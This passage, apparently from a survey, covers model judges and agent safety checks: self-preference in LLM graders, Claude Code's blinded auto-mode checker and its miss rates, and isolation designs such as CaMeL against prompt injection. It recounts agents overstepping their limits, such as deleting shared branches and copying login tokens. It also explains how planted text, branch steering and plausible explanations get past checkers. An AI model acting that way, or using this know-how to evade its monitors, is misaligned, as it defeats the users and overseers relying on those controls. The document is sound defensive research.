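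In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each judge which answer it had written. When the judge's own answer was wrong, recognising it had a correlation of 0.63 with preferring it.

Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. This made the main judges worse at recognising their answers and better at rejecting the wrong ones. The table gives the results for four more judges. The middle column covers only pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong.

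| Judge | Chose the rival's right answer | Recognised its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

Two checks suggest that the synonyms did not work simply by making the answers worse. The same edits had much less effect on judges when neither answer was their own, and human raters found no difference in quality across 500 examples. It is less clear that reduced recognition caused the improvement. Recognition fell by only one to three points among the additional judges, and Mistral Small, which hardly ever identified its own answer, improved the most.

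Disguising an answer can also hurt accuracy when the judge's own answer is right. Over all pairs with one right answer, disguise raised accuracy for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.1 points for Llama 4 Maverick. A strong model's answer is usually the better one, so its preference for its own answer is often a useful signal.

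Similar edits worked on code. A separate model rewrote programs by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B in a different style without changing what the programs did. When these two models judged their own faulty programs against correct programs by six other models, their accuracy rose in 8 of the 12 pairings and stayed the same in the other 4.

### Why fuller paraphrasing brought the preference back

Mahbub and Feng also tried removing every difference in style, to see whether this would help more than changing two words had. They had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers sounded like the judge, but self-recognition and harmful self-preference both increased.

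Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that a judge can recognise its own answer by content as well as style. When the answers share a style, the judge chooses the one it agrees with, which is usually its own. They call this shared belief.

They then set the two influences against each other by having the judge write a reason for the rival's option and the rival write a reason for the judge's option. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when the reason for it was in their own words. The two weaker judges became less accurate, apparently because the rival's reason strengthened their belief in their original choice.

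Rewording an answer cannot hide what it claims, so it cannot remove the influence of beliefs the judge shares with the answer's writer. A judge needs its own view of what is correct to grade anything, so it should not ignore that view, but it should check it against the passage before relying on it.

A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that judges paraphrased answers less convincingly when they disagreed with them. Having a neutral model rewrite both answers would avoid this, but Mahbub and Feng left the effect of altering both answers to future work. For now, they recommend that a model not judge its own answers and that several judges vote.

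### How much of this is really self-preference

A judge that chooses its own wrong answer may simply not know the right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues raised this objection to studies of harmful self-preference in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026). These studies include only questions that the judge got wrong, which are often the ones it finds hardest to grade.

Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, which the judge then compares with the same correct answer. On a set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers about 54% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 34% of the time, so only the difference of about 20 points counts as self-preference.

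Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier sets of experiments, with 16 judge models and 37,448 comparisons. It accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table gives examples, including three of the judges from Mahbub and Feng's reading test.

| Judge and task | Chance of choosing its own wrong answer | Difference from other models' wrong answers (points) |
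|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, reading | 35.3% | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading | 33.5% | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading | 30.0% | −6.5 |

The remaining preference was often strongest in larger models. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict did not reliably reduce it, and sometimes increased it in Qwen models.

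The two papers' definitions of self-preference partly differ. If a judge and another model give the same wrong answer, the judge may favour both copies because it believes the answer is right. That judge shows no self-preference by Roytburg and colleagues' measure, but it does show what Mahbub and Feng call shared belief. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because disguising the author can help only if the judge treats its own answers differently from others'. If the judge doesn't know the subject, it needs a reliable source to check the answers against, or a more capable model should replace it.

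### What the judge still needs to see

A judge needs the question, the answer, the rubric and whatever evidence shows whether the answer is right. Whether to include an agent's account of its own actions is harder to decide. Even the parts a judge needs can affect grades in unwanted ways. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shifted with the order of the rubric items and with the score attached to a reference answer. A designer can't remove the rubric, but can keep its wording and order the same for every answer.

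A judge may not use the evidence it is given. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, April 2026) studied judges that compare two answers to a question about a picture. GPT-4o agreed with human graders in 66.5% of cases with the picture and 65.5% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only two points without the picture, and LLaVA-1.6-34B did slightly better.

The judges relied largely on how informative the answers looked. In one example, the question was about the name of a park, which wasn't visible in the picture. One answer correctly noted this, but the judge preferred another that gave an invented name and claimed it was carved on a bench. When the researchers put the question to the same model directly, it answered that the name wasn't visible.

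GPT-4o agreed with the human graders 85% of the time when they had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26% of the time when they had preferred the less informative one. The graders preferred the more informative answer in about two-thirds of the cases, so a judge could score respectably overall while ignoring the picture. Making the two answers similar in length reduced the bias toward more informative answers, but most of it remained.

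Zou and colleagues improved the results by having the judge correct both answers against the picture, merge them into a single reference text, and then compare the original answers with that text. GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders rose to 75.8%. When the less informative answer was the better one, agreement rose from 26% to 45%, which is still worse than guessing. For one of the smaller judges, the extra step nearly doubled the time per comparison, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

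### A grading prompt before and after blinding

Suppose a shop uses a model judge to grade its customer-service chatbot, which it calls Orchid. The original prompt might be:

> Grade the answer below. It is the second attempt by our own model, Orchid. The first attempt scored 2.5. If Orchid's average stays below 4, we will have to withdraw it.
>
> **Customer's question:** I bought these headphones 20 days ago and the left side has gone silent. Can I return them?
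>
> **Shop policy:** Customers may return unopened goods within 14 days of purchase and faulty goods within 30 days.
>
> **Answer to grade:** Orchid here, happy to help! Yes, you can return faulty goods within 30 days of purchase, so you have 10 days left.
>
> **Criteria:** Check each claim against the policy. Then give 0 to 5 points for accuracy and completeness. A false claim about the policy limits the score to 2.

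The blinded version would be:

> Grade the answer below.
>
> **Customer's question:** I bought these headphones 20 days ago and the left side has gone silent. Can I return them?
>
> **Shop policy:** Customers may return unopened goods within 14 days of purchase and faulty goods within 30 days.
>
> **Answer to grade:** Happy to help! Yes, you can return faulty goods within 30 days of purchase, so you have 10 days left.
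>
> **Criteria:** Check each claim against the policy. Then give 0 to 5 points for accuracy and completeness. A false claim about the policy limits the score to 2.

The second prompt leaves out the author, the attempt number, the earlier score and the threat of withdrawal. The program that runs the grading can store all of these and apply the pass mark after the judge has answered. The edit to the answer removes only the chatbot's name, because deleting the whole greeting would change the tone, which matters if the shop later adds friendliness to the criteria.

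The policy has to stay in the prompt, because without it a judge might approve any confident answer about returns. Some facts about an author also belong there, as part of the grading criteria. For example, a judge marking a ten-year-old's essay needs to know what standard to expect, but not the child's name or last grade.

If Orchid runs on the same model as the judge, the judge may still recognise its own wording, so the shop should use a different model to grade Orchid's answers. The shop can then test the prompt on a sample of answers. Restoring the deleted details should leave the grades almost unchanged. Replacing the policy with one that allows only 14 days for faulty goods should lower this answer's score sharply. If it doesn't, the judge is not applying the policy, which is a problem that removing the author's name will not fix.

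## Checking an agent's actions without reading its explanations

Unlike a wrong grade, a deleted database may be impossible to restore, so a model that checks an agent's commands has to decide before each one runs. The agent explains itself as it works, and its explanations could make a risky command sound justified, so Anthropic built a checker that never receives them.

The checker is part of Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. When Anthropic introduced the checker in March 2026, Claude Code normally asked the user before taking such actions, and users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them. The main alternatives were a restricted environment that took effort to configure and a setting that let the agent do anything without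 asking.

In auto mode, a second model (originally Claude Sonnet 4.6) approves or blocks actions in the user's place. It is mainly meant to catch overreach, where an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would allow. Anthropic's incident log included cases where agents deleted shared branches (separate lines of work in a code repository) after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database.

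### What the checker receives

Many actions don't go through the checker. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files unchecked, and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes afterwards. The checker reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

| Part of the session | Does the checker receive it? |
|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes |
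| The commands the agent has run or proposes to run | Yes |
| The agent's messages and reasoning | No |
| The agent's description of each command | No |
| Command output, file contents and web pages | No |

Anthropic removed the agent's prose so that the agent could not talk the checker into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. An agent can mislead the checker without meaning to. If it has mistaken a colleague's files for its own, it will say that the files are its own, and a checker that accepts this will repeat the mistake.

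*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) suggests that honest explanations can mislead a judge as much as deliberate persuasion. In tests of 14 model judges in October 2026, the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers fell by an average of 12.7 percentage points when the answers came with a plausible explanation, and by 12.5 points when the explanation was written to persuade. The drop averaged about 20 points for open models and was smaller for most commercial ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. These judges graded answers rather than commands, so the size of the effect may differ when a judge checks an agent's actions.

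Anthropic removed the tool results to protect the checker from prompt injection, because a checker that never reads web pages or files can't directly follow instructions planted in them. Anthropic argues that the checker rarely needs this material. If instructions on a web page lead the agent to try to send the user's passwords to an unknown site, the checker can block this without reading the page, because the user never requested the transfer. The agent does read the page, so a separate scanner first checks it for suspicious content and adds a warning if it finds any.

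### One request from start to finish

Anthropic gives an example based on its incident log. A user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects those that match a pattern and proposes a command to delete them. Suppose it adds that nobody needs these branches any more. The checker receives the user's request and the agent's commands, but not the list of branches or the agent's assurance.

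In the first stage, the checker gives a one-word verdict under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the checker flags the deletion, the same model reads the same text again, but the final instruction now asks it to reason before deciding. It compares the command with a list of things to block, then considers whether an exception applies and whether the user authorised the action. The checker should block this command because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

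Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent and tells it to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. The agent might delete only the local branches or ask the user what to do. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code brings in the user.

### How often the March version was wrong

Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The table shows the share of harmless actions the checker blocked (the false-positive rate) and the share of harmful actions it let through (the false-negative rate).

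| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreach missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but also let more harmful actions through. At the final false-alarm rate, a user would see about one wrong refusal in every 250 ordinary actions. The agent can usually continue by another route after a refusal, which is less disruptive than ending the session.

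The 17% figure represents about nine missed actions out of only 52, so a standard 95% confidence interval is wide, running from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. By late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation required a user's approval to specify both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch the agent would overwrite.

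*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) independently tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 prompts that left the scope or risk of a task unstated. The prompts led to 253 actions, and auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe ones, partly because 93 of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which skip the checker. Among the 160 actions it examined, the checker still missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The study used unusually difficult requests, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's figures for ordinary use, but they show how much the checker depends on clear instructions from the user.

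### Adding or removing parts of the conversation

Anthropic also tested the checker with more and less of the conversation. When it added the agent's messages and the tool results, the checker did worse on the overreach test. When it removed the user's messages and left only the commands, the checker missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic settled on giving the checker the user's messages and the commands.

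This comparison supports the design but doesn't show why it works. Anthropic published no figures for the comparison and added the agent's messages and the tool results at the same time, so either could have worsened performance. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to frame its own conduct. The first explanation would apply even if the agent's messages had no persuasive effect.

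OpenAI gives the checker in its coding agent, Codex, much more to read. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The checker can also look things up, though it rarely does. It reviews only actions that would cross the boundary of a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach.

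*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) reported that this checker, running on GPT-5.4 Thinking, caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Anthropic's checker caught 83% of its overreach cases, but those cases were real and the two checkers review different sets of actions, so the figures can't show which design is better.

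Another model can still monitor the agent's reasoning when the checker doesn't see it. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary. A checker that sees only actions can catch an agent that hides its intentions, while a monitor that reads the chain of thought may catch harmful intentions when the agent's actions still look innocent.

### What the checker can't trace

Without tool results, the checker often can't tell where a detail in a command came from. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" on a shared cluster, and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123. The agent may have found that name in a list of the user's jobs, picked the closest match from everyone's jobs, or made it up. The command looks the same in each case. Anthropic accepted this limitation to get better protection against prompt injection.

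The same gap can lead the checker to block harmless commands. For example, an agent's script may include a command to delete the folder named by a variable. If that name came from an earlier command's output, the checker cannot determine which folder would be deleted. Anthropic's current rules block such a command until the user names the folder or the agent writes the full path into the command.

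When one agent delegates a task to another, its instructions appear where the second agent would normally receive a user's message. A checker that saw only the second agent's session would treat everything as authorised by a person. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the checker can still compare it with the user's request.

### Adding facts the agent did not write

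At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the checker might allow risky actions when it knew too little about the user's environment. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the checker by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded mainly by giving the checker more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. Anthropic also added rules for handling sensitive data.

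The checker's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks. That total includes attacks Anthropic had seen while making the changes, so a separate set that Apollo kept back gives better evidence. On that set, the improved checker caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

In March, Anthropic improved the checker by withholding the agent's claims about its own actions, along with text that outsiders might have written. Over the following months, it improved the checker again by adding facts that Claude Code collects for itself. These changes are compatible because the withheld and added information came from different sources.

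Suppose the agent wants to run a command that would discard recent changes to some files. It might write, "There is no unsaved work here, so this is safe." Claude Code withholds that sentence from the checker and runs a standard command that lists unsaved changes, then gives the checker the result. If the agent has overlooked someone's work, its sentence will repeat the error, but the list will show the work. A checker gains most from information that is likely to be right even when the agent is wrong.

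The added facts also leave little room for hidden instructions, such as the meeting date that one model passed to another in the earlier email example.

### An independent test of added facts

A command's text may not reveal what it will do. For example, "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but each project defines the command, and one project's version might delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checker called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then gives the checking model a short report of what changed. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

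Wu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command deleted or overwrote a protected file. They paired each task with a harmless one that had the same request and command. GLM-5.3-Flash was the agent, and GPT-5.6 Luna checked its actions. With no checker, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

| What the checker read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
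|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Whole conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Whole conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Without the report, reading the whole conversation made the checker more cautious than reading the command alone. It prevented more harm but also blocked more of the harmless twins. This partly conflicts with Anthropic's finding that extra conversation made its checker worse at catching overreach. The conversation in Wu and colleagues' test included tool results, which may sometimes have revealed what a script contained.

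Once the checker had the observed effects, it did best without the conversation, with one harmful outcome compared with eight. Each task was run only once, so the difference could easily shrink in a larger test. The tasks also favoured the command-only version, because no user had asked for the destructive change. In ordinary work a user may want a file deleted, and the checker would need to see the request to know that.

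Showing the model a command's observed effects helped far more than having it predict them. When it predicted the effects, it still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins because it remained uncertain.

Wu and colleagues also ran Claude Code's auto mode on the same tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the checker instead of a Claude model, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When they replaced the built-in check with Caper and kept the same agent and checking model, the rate fell to 6.9%. Caper's checker did read the conversation, so the improvement came from adding facts rather than removing claims. On another set of 682 tasks, where the harm was less often hidden inside a program, the rate fell only from 14.8% to 10.0%.

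Trial runs have limits. Restoring a copy of the workspace can't unsend a message, so Wu and colleagues disabled network access. A program might also behave differently in the trial than it would later.

### Comparing the checker with people

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans in August 2026, after comparing it with human reviewers. A research company paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed.

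The testers became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. None of their own files were at risk, so they may also have been less careful than people working on their own projects. The result is good evidence that a model can outperform people clicking through requests. It doesn't show how much blinding contributed, because Anthropic didn't include an unblinded checker in the comparison.

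Anthropic published these results about its own product. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported that an outside security researcher had got past the check, and that in a few runs the check then blocked the agent's own attempt to clean up.

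### How much protection came from blinding

The August results included a prompt injection test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But without any added safeguards, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success, so the checker had almost nothing to catch. Auto mode also includes the scanner that warns the agent about suspicious content, so even the small difference in success rates can't be attributed to blinding alone.

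OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had more room to improve on the same test. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access to the computer and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, whose checker reads tool results. A checker that sees tool results may therefore still help, although Auto-review also keeps the agent in a sandbox, which may explain some of the drop. The difference between the two companies' products mostly reflects how well the agents resisted the attacks, so it doesn't show which checker is better designed.

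The checker relies on the user's messages, which creates a weakness that hiding the agent's explanations can't fix. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026, before auto mode existed. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that mixed a harmful request with routine instructions, and Claude carried out the request in 24 of 25 runs. A checker that looks for conflicts with the user's instructions would have found none, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files and websites the agent could reach would have stopped the attack.

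## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

Claude Code's permission check never receives the web pages and files that the agent reads, but the agent still reads them before deciding what to do next. Stricter isolation keeps such text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, June 2025) describes six ways to build agents on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

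Suppose an email assistant can search a user's inbox and send messages. The user writes, "Find Maria's new address in her last email and send her the contract." An ordinary assistant reads the email in the same context as the user's request, so it may obey instructions that an attacker planted in a message that appears to come from Maria. Willison (2025), in a commentary on the six designs, recommends assuming that anyone who gets text into the context controls everything the model does next, including its use of tools.

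### Why spotting attacks is not enough

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why filters that scan emails for planted instructions miss the more sophisticated attacks. Early attacks were often blunt commands, but the most effective ones now resemble scams aimed at office workers, with a plausible business reason for each request. Recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the background it would need to do so.

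Filters also look better in tests than they are, because most tests use a fixed set of attacks. In *AutoDojo* (June 2026), Ma, Li and colleagues had a model rewrite its attacks after learning only whether earlier attempts had succeeded. A filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, the rate rose from zero to 4.6%. With PIGuard, the agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because it removed harmless text they needed.

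Developers can also train the model to resist attacks. In the August test described in the previous section, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without added safeguards. But an attacker can send many emails. If each attempt had an independent 0.09% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

Isolation withholds all outside text from the acting model, whether or not the text is malicious. No one has to recognise an attack, and rewording an attack doesn't help it reach the model. But the model also loses the useful text.

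### Three ways to hide text from a model

One of the six designs removes the user's message after a model has used it. For example, a user might ask the assistant to find emails about an order and paste in text from a website. A model turns the request into a search query with a sender and a date range. A program then runs the query, deletes the user's message from the context, and has the model summarise the results. Instructions hidden in the pasted text can't directly affect the summary, because the model no longer has that text. They can still distort the query, so the assistant might search for the wrong emails.

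This design doesn't protect against instructions in the emails that the search returns. It works better when the records are trustworthy, as in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. When the chatbot writes its reply, it has the dealer's current offers but not the customer's message.

Another design processes each document separately. Suppose the user wants this month's invoices sent to an accountant. The assistant starts one copy of a model for each email. Each copy has no tools and may only answer yes or no when asked whether its email contains an invoice. An ordinary program collects the emails marked "yes" and forwards them. A malicious email can at worst get itself forwarded, which its sender could also have done by attaching a fake invoice. It can't change the recipient or affect how the assistant treats any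 other email.

That guarantee depends on narrow answers, like the meeting date in the earlier example. It would fail if another model read free-text summaries of the emails before acting, or opened the invoices to write a covering note.

Maria's address doesn't fit into a yes or no. For such cases, Willison proposed an arrangement of two models in April 2023. One can act but never reads outside text, and the other reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program passes material between them:

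1. The acting model reads the user's request and asks for Maria's last email.
2. The program fetches the email and stores it under a label, such as EMAIL. The acting model sees only the label.
3. The acting model asks for the new address in EMAIL. The reading model finds it, and the program stores the answer as ADDRESS.
4. The acting model asks the program to send the contract to ADDRESS. The program fills in the real address as it sends the message.

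The email can't make the assistant delete files or search for passwords, because the acting model receives neither the email nor the reading model's answer. But the email can still mislead the reading model. If it contains a false address, the assistant sends the contract to a stranger, and the acting model can't detect the error because it receives only the word ADDRESS.

The same weakness applies when the reading model drafts a reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker could get the model to include private details from other emails it has read, or instructions aimed at the recipient's assistant. The arrangement protects the choice of actions but doesn't ensure that the content passing through them is true or safe.

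The strictest of the six designs lets a model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. An assistant built this way could open the user's calendar but couldn't answer questions about what's on it.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan and tracing the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds a way to catch some false data. The acting model writes its whole plan as a short program before anything reads an email. For the request about Maria, the plan might be:

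```
message = latest_email(sender="Maria")
address = ask_reader("What is the new address?", message)
send_email(to=address, attachment="contract.pdf")
```

A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs this program. The program fixes which tools the assistant may use, in what order and under what conditions, so the email can supply a value for `address` but can't add a fourth line.

The interpreter also tags each value with where it came from and whether it is secret. A value calculated from others inherits their tags, so `address` is marked as coming from an email. Before each sensitive action, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the policy allows contracts to go only to addresses from the user or the user's contact list, the interpreter blocks this message or asks the user to approve it.

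The tags show where an address came from, but not whether it is correct. Maria's real address and a false one would both be tagged as coming from an email, so the policy blocks both. This stops the attack, but it also stops the task the user wanted unless a person steps in.

Some false content passes even a strict policy. If the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, a malicious calendar invitation can't change the recipient, but it can add an invented meeting to the schedule. The policy still allows the altered schedule to be sent because the user asked to send calendar data to that person.

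False content can also affect which part of the plan runs. If the plan says to delete a meeting when an email cancels it, a false cancellation will delete the meeting. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and found that deceptive elements on a web page could make the agent follow a harmful branch of its own plan. Checking the reading model's answer against the page's code or with another model didn't reliably prevent this. They tested the system without CaMeL's policies, which are hard to apply to a mouse click because its effect depends on what is on the screen.

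A fixed plan protects the user only if the plan is narrow. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with its policy checks switched off and asked it to follow the instructions in a file. In two runs, the acting model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction the file contained, and an attack succeeded.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a plan changes a variable only if the user's bank balance is above a certain amount. An unchanged variable then reveals something about the balance, but CaMeL doesn't mark it as secret. Garby and colleagues designed a programming language that closes this gap, and they proved its guarantees with the proof checker Lean.

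Correctly blocking a request can still leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs about a small agent that handles private notes and uses CaMeL-style tags. The agent is secure however the reading model behaves, as long as outsiders can't see the details of blocked requests, which may reveal what is in the notes. Showing outsiders only which tool the agent tried to use is safe.

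### What isolation costs

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. It measures how many ordinary tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on all four areas in July. Garby and colleagues used only the banking tasks and compared CaMeL with and without its policy checks.

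| Tasks and model | Comparison | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All areas, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence → CaMeL | 61.9% → 30.9% |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL without policy checks → with them | 66.7% → 37.5% |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL without policy checks → with them | 70.8% → 37.5% |

Hu and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 41.5% to zero but also halved the number of completed tasks. They allowed the acting model three attempts at a working plan instead of the usual ten, which made CaMeL look slightly worse. They put the original paper's figure at about 35%. Among the ten defences Ma and colleagues compared, CaMeL gave the best protection overall but caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models tested.

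The banking results suggest that much of the loss comes from the policy checks, since CaMeL still hid outside text from the acting model when the checks were off. The estimates are rough because they come from only 16 banking tasks, each run three times. But a designer could reasonably start with the fixed plan and add policies only for the most harmful actions. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack that Garby and colleagues counted, the attack needed an action that the user's task would never include. A fixed plan generally stops those attacks without any policy.

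Garby and colleagues also built an agent that can mark selected outside data as trusted when it writes its plan. It completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, it failed to resist attacks in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When it couldn't mark data as trusted, the agent blocked this attack but completed fewer ordinary tasks (62.5% instead of 75% with Qwen3.7-plus).

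Isolation also requires more computation. Compared with an unprotected agent, Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process), and a version based on FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, used 29.6 times as many. FIDES plans one step at a time, so it sent the acting model the full history at every step.

Operating a computer is harder to plan in advance than using a few well-defined email tools. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged about five tool calls, while those for computer use averaged 41, many of them on fallback branches that never ran. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without isolation, the isolated version completed 28.4% on its first attempt. It completed 56.9% at least once in five attempts, but the extra attempts would help a user only if something could identify a successful one.

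### When the next step depends on a document

A model can't plan some requests before it reads the untrusted text. If the user writes, "Do everything on the to-do list that John emailed me," a plan written before reading the email can't include the tasks on the list. The acting model needs to see the email to carry out the request, but this lets John, or someone pretending to be John, decide what the assistant does.

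Requests that leave the choice of action to outside text are the easiest to attack. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where outside text determined the action, compared with 43.3% where the user had specified everything. An instruction planted in a to-do list can look like any other item, which makes it hard for a filter to detect.

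Fixing software from bug reports poses the same difficulty, because strangers may write the reports. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 232 such tasks with an attack planted in each report. An unprotected agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs but carried out 97.0% of the attacks. When the acting model received nothing from the report, it carried out none of the attacks, but it also fixed none of the bugs because it hadn't been told what was wrong.

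Their own system, Twin Agent, lets a little information through. A reading model receives the bug report and a record of everything the acting model has done so far, so it only needs to supply what is missing. It can send a hint of up to 100 characters about the next step, and a filter checks each hint. This system fixed 62.5% of the bugs and carried out none of the planted attacks, at about twice the cost of the unprotected agent.

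With hints of up to 200 characters, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of the AgentDojo tasks, about the same as the unprotected agent. Completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on the Slack tasks, but gains in the other areas offset this drop.

Twin Agent does not guarantee that attacks will fail. It relies on the observation that attacks on the strongest current models tend to need a lot of text, so a short hint will rarely be enough. When Hu and colleagues designed attacks specifically against it, 4.7% succeeded. Willison had already questioned a similar limit in an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, where a coding agent could see function names of up to 30 characters from an untrusted source. A creative attacker might still fit something harmful into a name of that length.

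### Fewer requests for approval

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (February 2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft argue that these comparisons overlook the main benefit of isolation. Many agents ask the user to approve each consequential action, yet tests usually score the unprotected agent as if it could act freely. An agent with tags needs to ask only when an action would break a policy. The researchers counted approvals, and the table shows their AgentDojo results with o3-mini, a model from early 2025.

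| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Uses tags and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also plans around the policies | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, the researchers' own system, takes the policies into account when it chooses its next step, so it can avoid actions that would need approval. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If John's to-do list has ten items, the user approves the list once instead of ten separate actions.

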